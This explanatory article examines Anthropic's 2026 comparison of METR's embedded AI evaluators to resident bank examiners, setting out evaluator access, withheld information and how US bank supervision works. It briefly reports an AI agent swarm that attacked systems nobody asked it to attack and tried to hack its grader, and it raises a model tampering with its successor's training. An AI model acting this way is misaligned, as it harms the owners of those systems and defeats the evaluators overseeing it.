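# Anthropic's comparison of METR's embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners

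## What did Anthropic compare with bank examiners, and why?

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave office space, company computers and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. To explain why a company would let outsiders in, Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The government agencies that supervise banks, inspecting them continually and making them correct problems, keep some of their own staff inside the largest ones. Each of these resident examiners works full time on a single bank, usually on its premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same comparison a month earlier, and critics began to dispute it within days.

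### Evaluation from the outside

Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies, along with ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that build the most capable AI models. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that does some of this testing, or checks the company's reasoning about it, so that the public doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word.

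METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit that split from another, the Alignment Research Center, around the end of 2023. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to a Chinese wire report, 东方财富网's *Anthropic兑现AI安全承诺 外部评估员获“员工级权限”审查模型风险* (2026).

Evaluators did most of that work from outside the company. In June 2026, METR (2026) examined the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 before its release through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests and receive answers without seeing the systems that produce them. The evaluators gave the model 38 of their hardest software tasks. It did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities, so METR relied on the trend among earlier models and on "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate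 frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That finding is useful, but evaluators cannot learn from an API test how a company trained its model or whether its staff follow the safety rules it has announced.

METR has also reviewed companies' documents. Anthropic issues periodic Risk Reports, which estimate how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered an early version of these reports, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. Several AI companies gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, then decided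 how much of it METR could disclose. METR still depended largely on what the companies provided.

### The September essay

Amodei proposed something closer in an essay that appeared on the weekend of September 12, 2026. Puel (2026) presented the full text to French readers that Saturday in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei gave two reasons for coming to this view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems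 that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could seize control of machines across the whole internet. METR was among the organisations that investigated the incident, and 东方财富网 reports that it went through thousands of logs and received company laptops for the purpose.

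Amodei proposed a three-step plan. In the first step, every frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic uses "embedded evaluator" to mean an outside assessor who works inside the company. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

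Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that third parties should confirm they have done so. It does not mean that companies should stop training models. A competitor cannot tell from a finished product how long its maker spent on safety, or whether somebody cut a test short to meet a launch date, and a company that slows down while its rivals only pretend to will lose ground. Amodei's plan therefore begins with embedded evaluators, which he called the key step for "verifiability". They would check that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave.

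Amodei first mentioned banks here, writing that employee-like access "has precedent in the banking industry", which sometimes has regulatory "supervisors" embedded among the staff. The comparison takes up half a sentence in his summary of the first step. Large banks do business with outsiders in the building, which shows that the arrangement is workable, but this is not evidence that the outsiders catch what they are there to catch, and Amodei did not present it as such.

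Two of Amodei's chief rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei later described the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own across the industry. The steps are similar but not identical, because a company could keep a promise to partner with an auditor without giving that auditor a staff login.

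### The October announcement

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. It also says that working inside the company lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled, and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

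METR meanwhile published another pre-release evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. METR may publish its analyses without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can insist on removing certain kinds of information. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and had begun talking to Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a caution from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

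Five days later METR published a critical review of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, but the review did not come out of the new arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had taken on the job before the October announcement. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic had just described, and Anthropic still had the right to stop publication altogether.

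Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and how it trains models. Anthropic therefore shows the material to third parties, who give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. It wants to "close the gap" between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

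The public has a better reason to want secrecy about a weakness that attackers could exploit than about the details of a training run, which Anthropic keeps secret largely because competitors would like to have them. An embedded evaluator is a reasonable response to both kinds of secrecy, provided that the evaluator sees enough and can speak freely about it.

The October post applied the banking comparison to this problem. Anthropic argued that a bank knows its own risks in more detail than outsiders do, so supervisors place resident examiners in the largest banks so that a third party will notice in advance if a bank's risk-taking might endanger the public. Both 春夏冬 and 东方财富网 report the passage in these terms. Amodei's September essay had cited banks to show that companies can tolerate outsiders on the premises, and the October post went further by giving a reason to have them there. That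 reason applies fairly well to AI, because a frontier developer also knows things about its product that nobody outside can see, and strangers would also bear much of the harm if it went wrong. The comparison fits less well on reporting, since a bank examiner reports to a government agency and mostly keeps the findings from the public, whereas Anthropic wants METR's conclusions to reach the public directly.

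Anthropic uses the bank examiner comparison to justify an unusual degree of openness, but in a note to the post it also uses the comparison to justify a limit. It does not routinely show evaluators the architecture of its models, meaning their internal design. According to 春夏冬's summary of the note, evaluators resemble bank examiners in that they also work with other companies, so Anthropic has to guard against accidental leaks. Information about architecture would do a lot of damage if it leaked and usually has little bearing on risk. Where it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The concern is natural, since Anthropic's evaluators have also worked with OpenAI, Google and Meta.

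The announcement would also have helped Anthropic with investors, even if nobody had been worried about swarms of agents. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, and 东方财富网 reports that a large part of that week's presentation to investors dealt with safety practices.

### A vantage point without legal power

"Vantage point" is Anthropic's phrase, from the Accenture announcement. The company claims that evaluators working inside it can assess how it operates, check that it is keeping its safety commitments and spot what it has missed. The October post said that evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and authority to assess risks in substance, and freedom to publish. The third of these comes closest to a power, but it covers only assessing risks.

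Nothing in these descriptions would let METR halt a training run or block a release. In September, Anthropic wrote, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility," and added that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but do not reduce it.

A resident bank examiner has authority as well as an inside view. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, while the evaluators Amodei proposed can only investigate and report. Her comments appear in a Chinese account of CNBC's story, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

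Amodei's use of the word "supervisor" left room for misunderstanding. In banking, a supervisor is an official whose agency can give orders, so readers of an essay about restraining AI companies may well assume that METR would have similar authority. Within four days of the essay, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that if Amodei really believed METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, something had gone badly wrong with the policy. Anthropic's writing supports only the narrower claim that people inside a company can see things that outsiders cannot.

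A large bank has to accept its examiners, whereas Anthropic stressed in October that it was bringing evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic also said that every frontier developer should do the same. Amodei has since tried to move AI toward a similar requirement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for possible legislation on frontier AI. Such a law could require a company to admit evaluators without requiring it to act on their findings.

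## How does resident examination at a large bank work?

A resident examiner works inside one bank but reports to an agency that supervises many. Agency officials outside the bank approve the examiners' plan for the year and review any important conclusion with them before the bank's managers hear it. Anthropic's comparison mentions only the examiner inside the bank, who depends on the agency at almost every step.

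### The agencies

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks, which include most of the largest ones. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, as well as state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an insured bank fails and supervises the other state-chartered banks it insures.

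A big banking group therefore deals with several sets of examiners. At JPMorgan Chase, the OCC supervises the national bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the parent company. A fourth agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, examines large banks for compliance with consumer-finance law.

To limit the overlap, a 1999 law requires the Fed to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's own supervisor. In October 2025 the Fed told its staff to examine a bank that has another supervisor only if relying on that agency was impossible. In April 2026 Guynn and Williams, who run the Fed's supervision division, softened the test to "not reasonably possible" in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, the memo that now governs how Fed examiners work. An examiner's belief that the Fed would do the examination differently still does not meet the test.

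The historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta said at an event transcribed in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025) that nobody would design from scratch the American system of bank supervision, which is divided among several agencies. Conti-Brown compared the system to the panda's thumb, an overgrown wrist bone that strips bamboo slowly but well enough. Most countries that borrowed the American style of supervision did not copy this division. Conti-Brown does see benefits in it, because the FDIC looks at banks with its insurance fund in mind and the Fed with the wider economy in mind.

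### From the 1860s to permanent teams

State governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s. Federal supervision followed the National Banking Act of 1863, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a study by Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor. The Act required national banks to back the paper money they issued by depositing government bonds with the Treasury. If a bank broke this or another requirement, the OCC could close it by putting it into receivership.

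OCC examiners also found banks that were behaving recklessly without breaking any law. They could demand a change, but had little to threaten a bank with if it refused. The OCC could act only if the bank had also broken a statutory requirement and the Comptroller was willing to close it, which might leave local businesses without a source of credit. Congress has since given the agencies milder sanctions, but examiners still spend much of their time on practices that no rule forbids. Supervisors have to use their judgment because, as Tarullo points out, Congress has never specified how safe they should make a bank.

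People disagree about what kind of job bank examination is. Conti-Brown recalled an argument from the 2010s between Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted supervisors to act as "cops on the beat" looking for culprits, and William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, who thought they were more like fire wardens trying to keep the building standing. Anyone who compares an AI evaluator to a bank examiner could have either role in mind.

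The early examiners visited a bank, went through its books and left. Regulators placed permanent teams at the largest banks because those banks had become too large for that method. The OCC says their "vast — and in some cases global" scope calls for constant monitoring and regular contact with managers and directors. An OCC handbook that was online in August 2009 already gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for assigning examiners full time to the largest banks. Tarullo argues that banks need supervision because they are hard for outsiders to judge, as Anthropic noted, and because they can expand some lines of business very fast. This helps explain the change, since an examiner who comes once a year may arrive after a new product has already become a large problem.

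### The examination year

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, the OCC counts everything its examiners do there during that cycle as the examination, rather than a single event. The OCC's handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) describes the process in detail.

Each midsize or large bank has an examiner-in-charge, who works on it full time and leads the team there. The OCC periodically moves these examiners to other banks. They report to a group of managers outside the bank, which the OCC calls the supervisory office. For the largest national banks, that office has traditionally been at headquarters in Washington, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) set out.

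The year starts with a plan, which the examiner-in-charge drafts with the resident examiners. It lists what they will examine each quarter, how many working days this will take and what expertise they need. A deputy comptroller, a senior OCC official, reviews and approves it. The examiners also discuss the plan with the bank's managers, so the bank knows roughly what to expect. Most of the work consists of testing whether the bank's systems for controlling risk are effective, and for this the examiners need managers to be available and records to be ready. Advance notice helps with that, though it would spoil a search for hidden wrongdoing.

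Examiners monitor the bank all year. Each quarter, generally within 55 days of its end, they review the bank's consolidated financial statements and update their assessment of its risks. They consider seven kinds of risk: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic. The OCC dropped an eighth, reputation, in March 2025. For each kind, they judge how much risk the bank is carrying and how well it manages that risk, then combine the two into an overall level. They also forecast whether that level will rise or fall over the next twelve months. A bank can carry a lot of risk and still satisfy its examiners if it understands the risk and has enough capital to survive a bad outcome.

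Resident examiners meet managers often. The OCC considers these conversations an important source of information, and its handbook instructs examiners to record them in the agency's systems. A risk manager's concern can therefore reach officials who have never visited the bank, and it stays on file after the examiner moves on.

When a subject needs more than monitoring, part of the team conducts a targeted examination, spending a set period on one product, function or risk. An examination of credit cards, for instance, might cover unpaid debts, fraud, the cost of low introductory interest rates and whether customers receive legally required disclosures. The examiner-in-charge holds a meeting at the start to explain the scope and an exit meeting to go over the conclusions. A focused review is shorter, and examiners often use one to find out whether a subject needs a full examination.

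Supervisors can also put the same question to several banks at once, in what they call a horizontal review. Comparing banks helps them notice unusual habits at one bank or a weakness that all its competitors share, which a resident team that knows one bank in depth may miss. In the Fed's April memo, Guynn and Williams nevertheless made horizontal reviews of the largest banks an exception, requiring the deputy director of supervision to decide that the benefits of each one outweigh its costs. They also tell examiners to measure banks against the Fed's expectations instead of the best practice in the group. Banks could fairly complain that the old approach turned one competitor's choice into an unwritten rule for everyone. But after the change, examiners will have fewer chances to learn what is normal across banks.

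When examiners find a weakness that the bank must correct, they issue a written supervisory finding. US agencies call the main kind a "matter requiring attention". The bank's managers then write an action plan that identifies the underlying cause, names the people responsible and sets dates. The directors are responsible for holding the managers to the plan.

At least once in each cycle, the OCC sends the bank's board of directors a report of examination containing the ratings, the main weaknesses and the corrections the bank has promised. After the directors have read it, the examiner-in-charge meets with them or with a committee that includes directors from outside the bank's management. Senior officials from the supervisory office should also attend. The ratings and reports are confidential.

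### Ratings

The agencies rate individual banks under a system called CAMELS, an acronym for the six things that examiners grade:

- **Capital adequacy:** whether the bank could absorb heavy losses
- **Asset quality:** how likely its borrowers are to repay
- **Management:** how well directors and executives run the bank and control its risks
- **Earnings:** whether its profits are sufficient and likely to last
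- **Liquidity:** whether it could pay out cash on demand
- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how far a change in interest rates or prices would hurt it

Examiners score each CAMELS component from 1 to 5, where 1 is best, and also give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The composite is a judgment and need not equal the average of the component scores. Examiners have sometimes given the management score more weight than the others, reasoning that bad management eventually damages everything else. The Fed has now told its examiners not to give it extra weight. In June 2026, *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) described a broader proposal to reshape CAMELS, made by the council through which the agencies coordinate their examinations.

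The Federal Reserve uses a separate rating system for large holding companies, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. It grades them on capital, on liquidity, and on governance and controls, but gives no composite grade. The four possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". In November 2025 the Fed decided that a company with a single deficient-1 could still count as well managed, a status that makes expansion easier. Previously, a company lost that status if it had even one deficient-1.

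### An example: a trading desk over its limit

Suppose a national bank limits one of its trading desks to a potential loss of $20 million on a bad day, as estimated by the bank's own models. A resident examiner who covers trading reads the bank's internal risk reports and sees that the desk's potential loss was $26 million four days in a row.

The examiner, who needs no one's permission to ask, begins by asking the bank's risk managers whether they knew about the excess and whether anyone had approved it. If a senior manager had agreed to it in advance for a sensible reason, the matter might end there. But the risk managers reply that they noticed the excess on the third day and approved it a week later.

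The examiner reports this to the examiner-in-charge, who decides whether to pursue it. One late approval may be a slip, so the examiner-in-charge orders a focused review of how the bank enforces trading limits. If the review significantly changes the year's plan, the supervisory office has to approve the change, and the team discusses it with the bank.

Next the examiners test the control themselves. They list every breach from the past year, compare the dates with the approvals, and read the internal auditors' papers about the trading desk. They find fifteen breaches, eleven of which managers approved only afterwards. This pattern now matters much more than the original $6 million, because a limit does little to restrain traders if they can exceed it and get approval later.

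Before the exit meeting, the examiner-in-charge takes the conclusion to the supervisory office, which has to support both the conclusion and the proposed remedy. Examiners may have trouble getting that support, because in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards that focus examiners on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as an effort by the regulators to rein in their own warnings and enforcement actions.

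Under the Fed's April memo, which covers the companies the Fed supervises, examiners who base a finding on a threat to a bank's safety must determine that the weakness has caused significant harm to the bank's financial condition or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". They also need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible. A $6 million excess would fall far short of this standard at a bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, so the examiners would have to argue that the same loose control could allow a far larger loss.

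Supporters of the new standards think that examiners had made too many complaints about paperwork and overlooked the dangers that cause banks to fail. That can happen, but a control usually fails on small things before it fails on a large one. The weakness at the trading desk, for example, is cheap to fix early but hard to prove serious until someone has lost a lot of money.

If a Fed-supervised bank discovers a weakness itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair, the Fed's examiners will normally treat it as a "supervisory observation", which does not bind the bank. This rewards honesty, but it also means that some serious weaknesses will never become formal findings.

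If the supervisory office agrees that the trading desk deserves a finding, the examiner-in-charge presents it at the exit meeting and asks senior managers to commit to a correction. A letter follows with the finding in writing. The bank's action plan might require the system to alert the chief risk officer on the day of any breach and prevent managers from approving a breach afterward. If the bank did nothing, the examiners could recommend an enforcement action, but more senior officials would decide whether to take it.

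Hill remarks that bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, but that power belongs to the agency. The resident examiner supplies the evidence and never tells a trader to sell anything.

Before closing a finding, examiners following the OCC's handbook check the paperwork and confirm that the repair works and will last. The Fed has moved away from this approach. Guynn and Williams tell its examiners to rely on the bank's internal auditors where their work is satisfactory, and to close a finding promptly once the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair holds. If it fails, they can issue a new finding. Banks had grounds to complain about delay. An inspector general concluded that Fed staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved problems, according to *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*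 (Campbell, 2026). Faster record-keeping would have addressed that complaint without making examiners more dependent on the bank's own auditors.

### Do examiners still sit inside the banks?

Resident examiners work on site at large banks, although the OCC spent several years trying to move many of them out. In December 2013 a panel of current and former supervisors from countries including Australia, Canada and Singapore reviewed the agency's work at the request of its head, Thomas Curry. American Banker reported that the panel recommended taking resident examiners out of the biggest banks. The OCC then had about 620 examiners in its large-bank programme, according to Compliance Week, and it planned to station fewer of them on site and assign its best specialists to industry-wide reviews. Curry worried that examiners would grow too close to the banks, and he wanted more of them to look for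 risks that several banks shared.

The OCC planned to move examiners out of the banks, but the number working on bank premises rose from 430 in 2015 to 517 by December 2017, according to an American Banker report on the end of the plan. That was about 65 percent of its large-bank examiners in both years. Joseph Otting, a former banker, cancelled the plan in his second week as Comptroller. The agency cited the price of Manhattan office space and the time examiners would lose travelling to and from the banks. The New York Fed had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 in-house examiners, but only a few had moved by then.

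The agencies have their own offices in each bank building, and examiners keep largely to themselves. Keith Noreika, who ran the OCC before Otting and had earlier represented banks as a lawyer, called the OCC's rooms "entirely sacred space" and recalled, "You weren't allowed to eat lunch with them." Noreika was defending the on-site system at the time, so he may have made the separation sound stricter than it was. Still, examiners are more separate from bank staff than Amodei implied when he described supervisors embedded among them.

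Examiners worked from home for a while during the pandemic. The ABA Banking Journal reported that a regulator told a bankers' conference to expect smaller on-site teams when they returned, with an examiner-in-charge and "a few key players" at the bank and others working remotely. The 2017 count is therefore a poor guide to how many examiners are on site on an ordinary day in 2026. But the OCC's handbook still provides for examiners to work full time at the largest and most complex banks.

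Worries about data security may bring some work back on site. In July 2026 the regulators said they would limit how they send and store banks' most sensitive information, and use alternatives such as reading it on the premises. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that they will also tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises the data. Anthropic also fears leaks, which is why it doesn't routinely show evaluators the architecture of its models. The bank regulators' approach reduces that risk while still letting them see the material.

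### Staffing and oversight in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made its comparison to resident bank examiners while the US government was cutting back that system of supervision. In September 2025 the OCC (2025) announced that it would divide its examiners into three groups, for large and global institutions, regional and midsize banks, and community banks. The first group covers banks with more than $500 billion in assets and those with a foreign parent, according to regreport.info's *OCC reorganizing its bank supervision, chief examiner offices* (2025). The second covers banks with between $30 billion and $500 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025) reported that the higher threshold could ease oversight of some of the country's largest regional lenders. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that the current Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, had also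 begun reviewing examiners' plans in order to drop work unrelated to material financial risk.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, set out to shrink the supervision division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, Banking Dive reported. A senator's letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) website shows that the cut applies to the Federal Reserve Board's own division. Regional Reserve Banks such as New York's employ the examiners inside banks, so the cut does not mean that nearly a third of those examiners are leaving. They will, however, have fewer people in Washington to set policy and review their work.

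Bank trade groups praised Bowman's new principles for examiners, the first version of the April memo, while her predecessor criticised them, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that supervisors had "sidelined" some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), six senators asked her whether this was true. Their letter relies on the newspaper's account and adds no evidence, but even a rumour of that kind could make an examiner hesitate before criticising a bank.

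Gould has also limited examiners' time. *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026), his June testimony to Congress, listed caps on examination workdays among the OCC's reforms for community banks. On September 28, two weeks after Amodei's essay, he announced limits on the days that examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). A cap on days makes obvious sense for a small bank that examiners visit occasionally, but it would be harder to apply to a resident team, whose members work at one bank all year. The June testimony suggests that Gould had small banks mainly in mind. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) describes another form of relief for small banks, a change under which up to 188 community banks may qualify to move to the 18-month cycle.

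### The European alternative

The euro area supervises its largest banks continuously without keeping a permanent team in each one. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the most significant banks, which number a little over a hundred. Each bank has a joint supervisory team, led by an ECB coordinator, with staff from the ECB and the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates.

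The joint team does much of what an American resident team does. It plans the year's work, studies the bank's data, meets its managers and carries out an annual assessment, but its members work mainly from their own offices. When supervisors want to go through loan files or test a risk model at the bank, the ECB sends an inspection team for a limited period, usually under a leader from outside the joint team. After the inspectors write their report, the joint team follows up with the bank.

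## How much can each team see?

METR's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and can use the company's internal tools and systems about as freely as its own risk assessment team can. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic's comparison to resident bank examiners rests mainly on the idea that people in this position learn things an outsider cannot.

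### What an insider can learn

For its 2025 review of an early Risk Report, METR received unpublished evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. This was far more than the public had. But METR could ask only about things it already knew of or suspected, and Anthropic supplied the documents.

Suppose Anthropic writes in a Risk Report that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. Someone testing the model through an API can't check this. A reviewer can ask how the monitoring works and get an accurate description of its design. An evaluator with a staff login could open the logs, notice that one research group's agents are missing, and ask why in person. Perhaps an engineer turned the monitor off during a fault and forgot to turn it back on. In that case nobody lied, but a reviewer would probably miss the gap because no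 document records it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for this kind of access. Apollo tests AI models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is good. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and Apollo points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier. Companies also use models internally long before selling them, and during that time a model with bad aims might tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends on a company's own procedures.

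Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the cybersecurity company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction. In comments that 凤凰网 took from CNBC, he said that outside tests can establish whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, an evaluator may need to see the instructions, tools and permissions around the model, the security controls, and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that no evaluator has triggered.

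METR had considerable inside access even before Anthropic's October announcement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of work that began on August 12, on terms that gave Anthropic broader redaction rights. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read the private version of the August Risk Report for a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

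*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one of the most useful things METR's evaluators learned was the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Anthropic's researchers can already be using a better, unreleased model to build its successor, while outsiders who follow product launches may assume they are using the one on sale. With the internal date, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected.

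Evaluators can also learn a lot without working on site. METR's October reviewers had no employee-like access, but examples of past misbehaviour in the internal version of the August Risk Report persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Anthropic could close much of the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see just by sharing better documents. But an evaluator on site can also find out which documents to ask for and whether they match what people actually do.

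### Three levels of access

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three levels according to how much they may see and how freely they may publish. At the first level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrowly defined study and provides only that. Evaluators at the second level receive a wider range of information. Those at the third have access like an employee's and can watch from inside as a model is trained and its safeguards operate.

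METR is the only evaluator at the third level so far. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and give narrower access, though this can still include a lot of material. For a trial review that SecureBio published in July, Anthropic provided an unredacted Risk Report and 110 pages of additional material, then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader access afterwards. Over time, Anthropic wants several evaluators at the third level, each publishing its own analysis.

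A first-level evaluator can do useful work on a well-defined question, such as whether a model gives dangerous help with a particular virus. But this kind of study is a poor way to find problems Anthropic has overlooked, because Anthropic would have to know about a problem to provide the right information. Only the third level is much like resident bank examination.

### What Anthropic keeps back

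Anthropic says it withholds a small number of predefined categories of information from METR's team, including customer data, the architecture of its models, and information covered by attorney-client privilege, the legal rule that lets people keep their communications with their lawyers confidential.

The first exclusion protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations with Claude. It also limits what the evaluators can learn, since customers use models in ways that no tester would think of. The evaluators will have to rely largely on Anthropic to tell them how a model behaves when customers use it. Anthropic could reduce that dependence by preparing anonymous samples of conversations, provided that METR could choose how to draw them.

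Anthropic allows exceptions for architecture, with internal approval, but expects them to be unusual. This policy is probably right for many risks. For example, an evaluator doesn't need to know how a model's layers fit together to test whether it will help someone break into a computer network.

But architecture can affect how easy a model is to supervise. Evaluators and companies rely heavily on reading models' chains of thought, and a design change that moved more of the reasoning into numbers nobody can read would weaken that safeguard. METR would need to know about such a change, but an evaluator who had never heard of it could not ask for an exception. The procedure therefore depends on someone at Anthropic recognising that the information matters and being willing to seek approval.

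METR's experience partly supports Anthropic's fear of leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, they probed its public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security as a result.

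Embedding evaluators may be safer than sending files to their own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that employee-like access allows deeper investigation under stronger security controls. The evaluators can read a sensitive document on Anthropic's hardware and leave it there, though they will still remember what they read.

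Anthropic deals with that problem by using an enforceable contract and separating the six from everyone else at METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already had similar rules. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

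This separation makes METR's team less like resident bank examiners. A resident examiner can learn from the supervisory office, or from a horizontal review, how other banks handle the same problem. METR's six evaluators cannot freely ask a colleague who has worked with OpenAI whether a gap in Anthropic's monitoring is normal. Even if they know Anthropic very well, they may have trouble telling whether its habits are unusually careless.

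### A bank examiner's right to look

Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code allows an examiner of a national bank to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. The bank has no list of categories that it may withhold. The examiner may also examine affiliated companies as far as necessary to understand their relations with the bank, and the bank can lose its charter if an affiliate refuses. Section 1820 gives FDIC examiners a similar power to make thorough examinations, and allows the federal banking agencies to take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

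Resident examiners can use a bank's internal systems and speak to its staff, as Hill told CNBC. They read individual borrowers' files, because a bank that lends to people who can't repay is in trouble however good its procedures look. They can also examine a trading model that the bank considers its most valuable secret.

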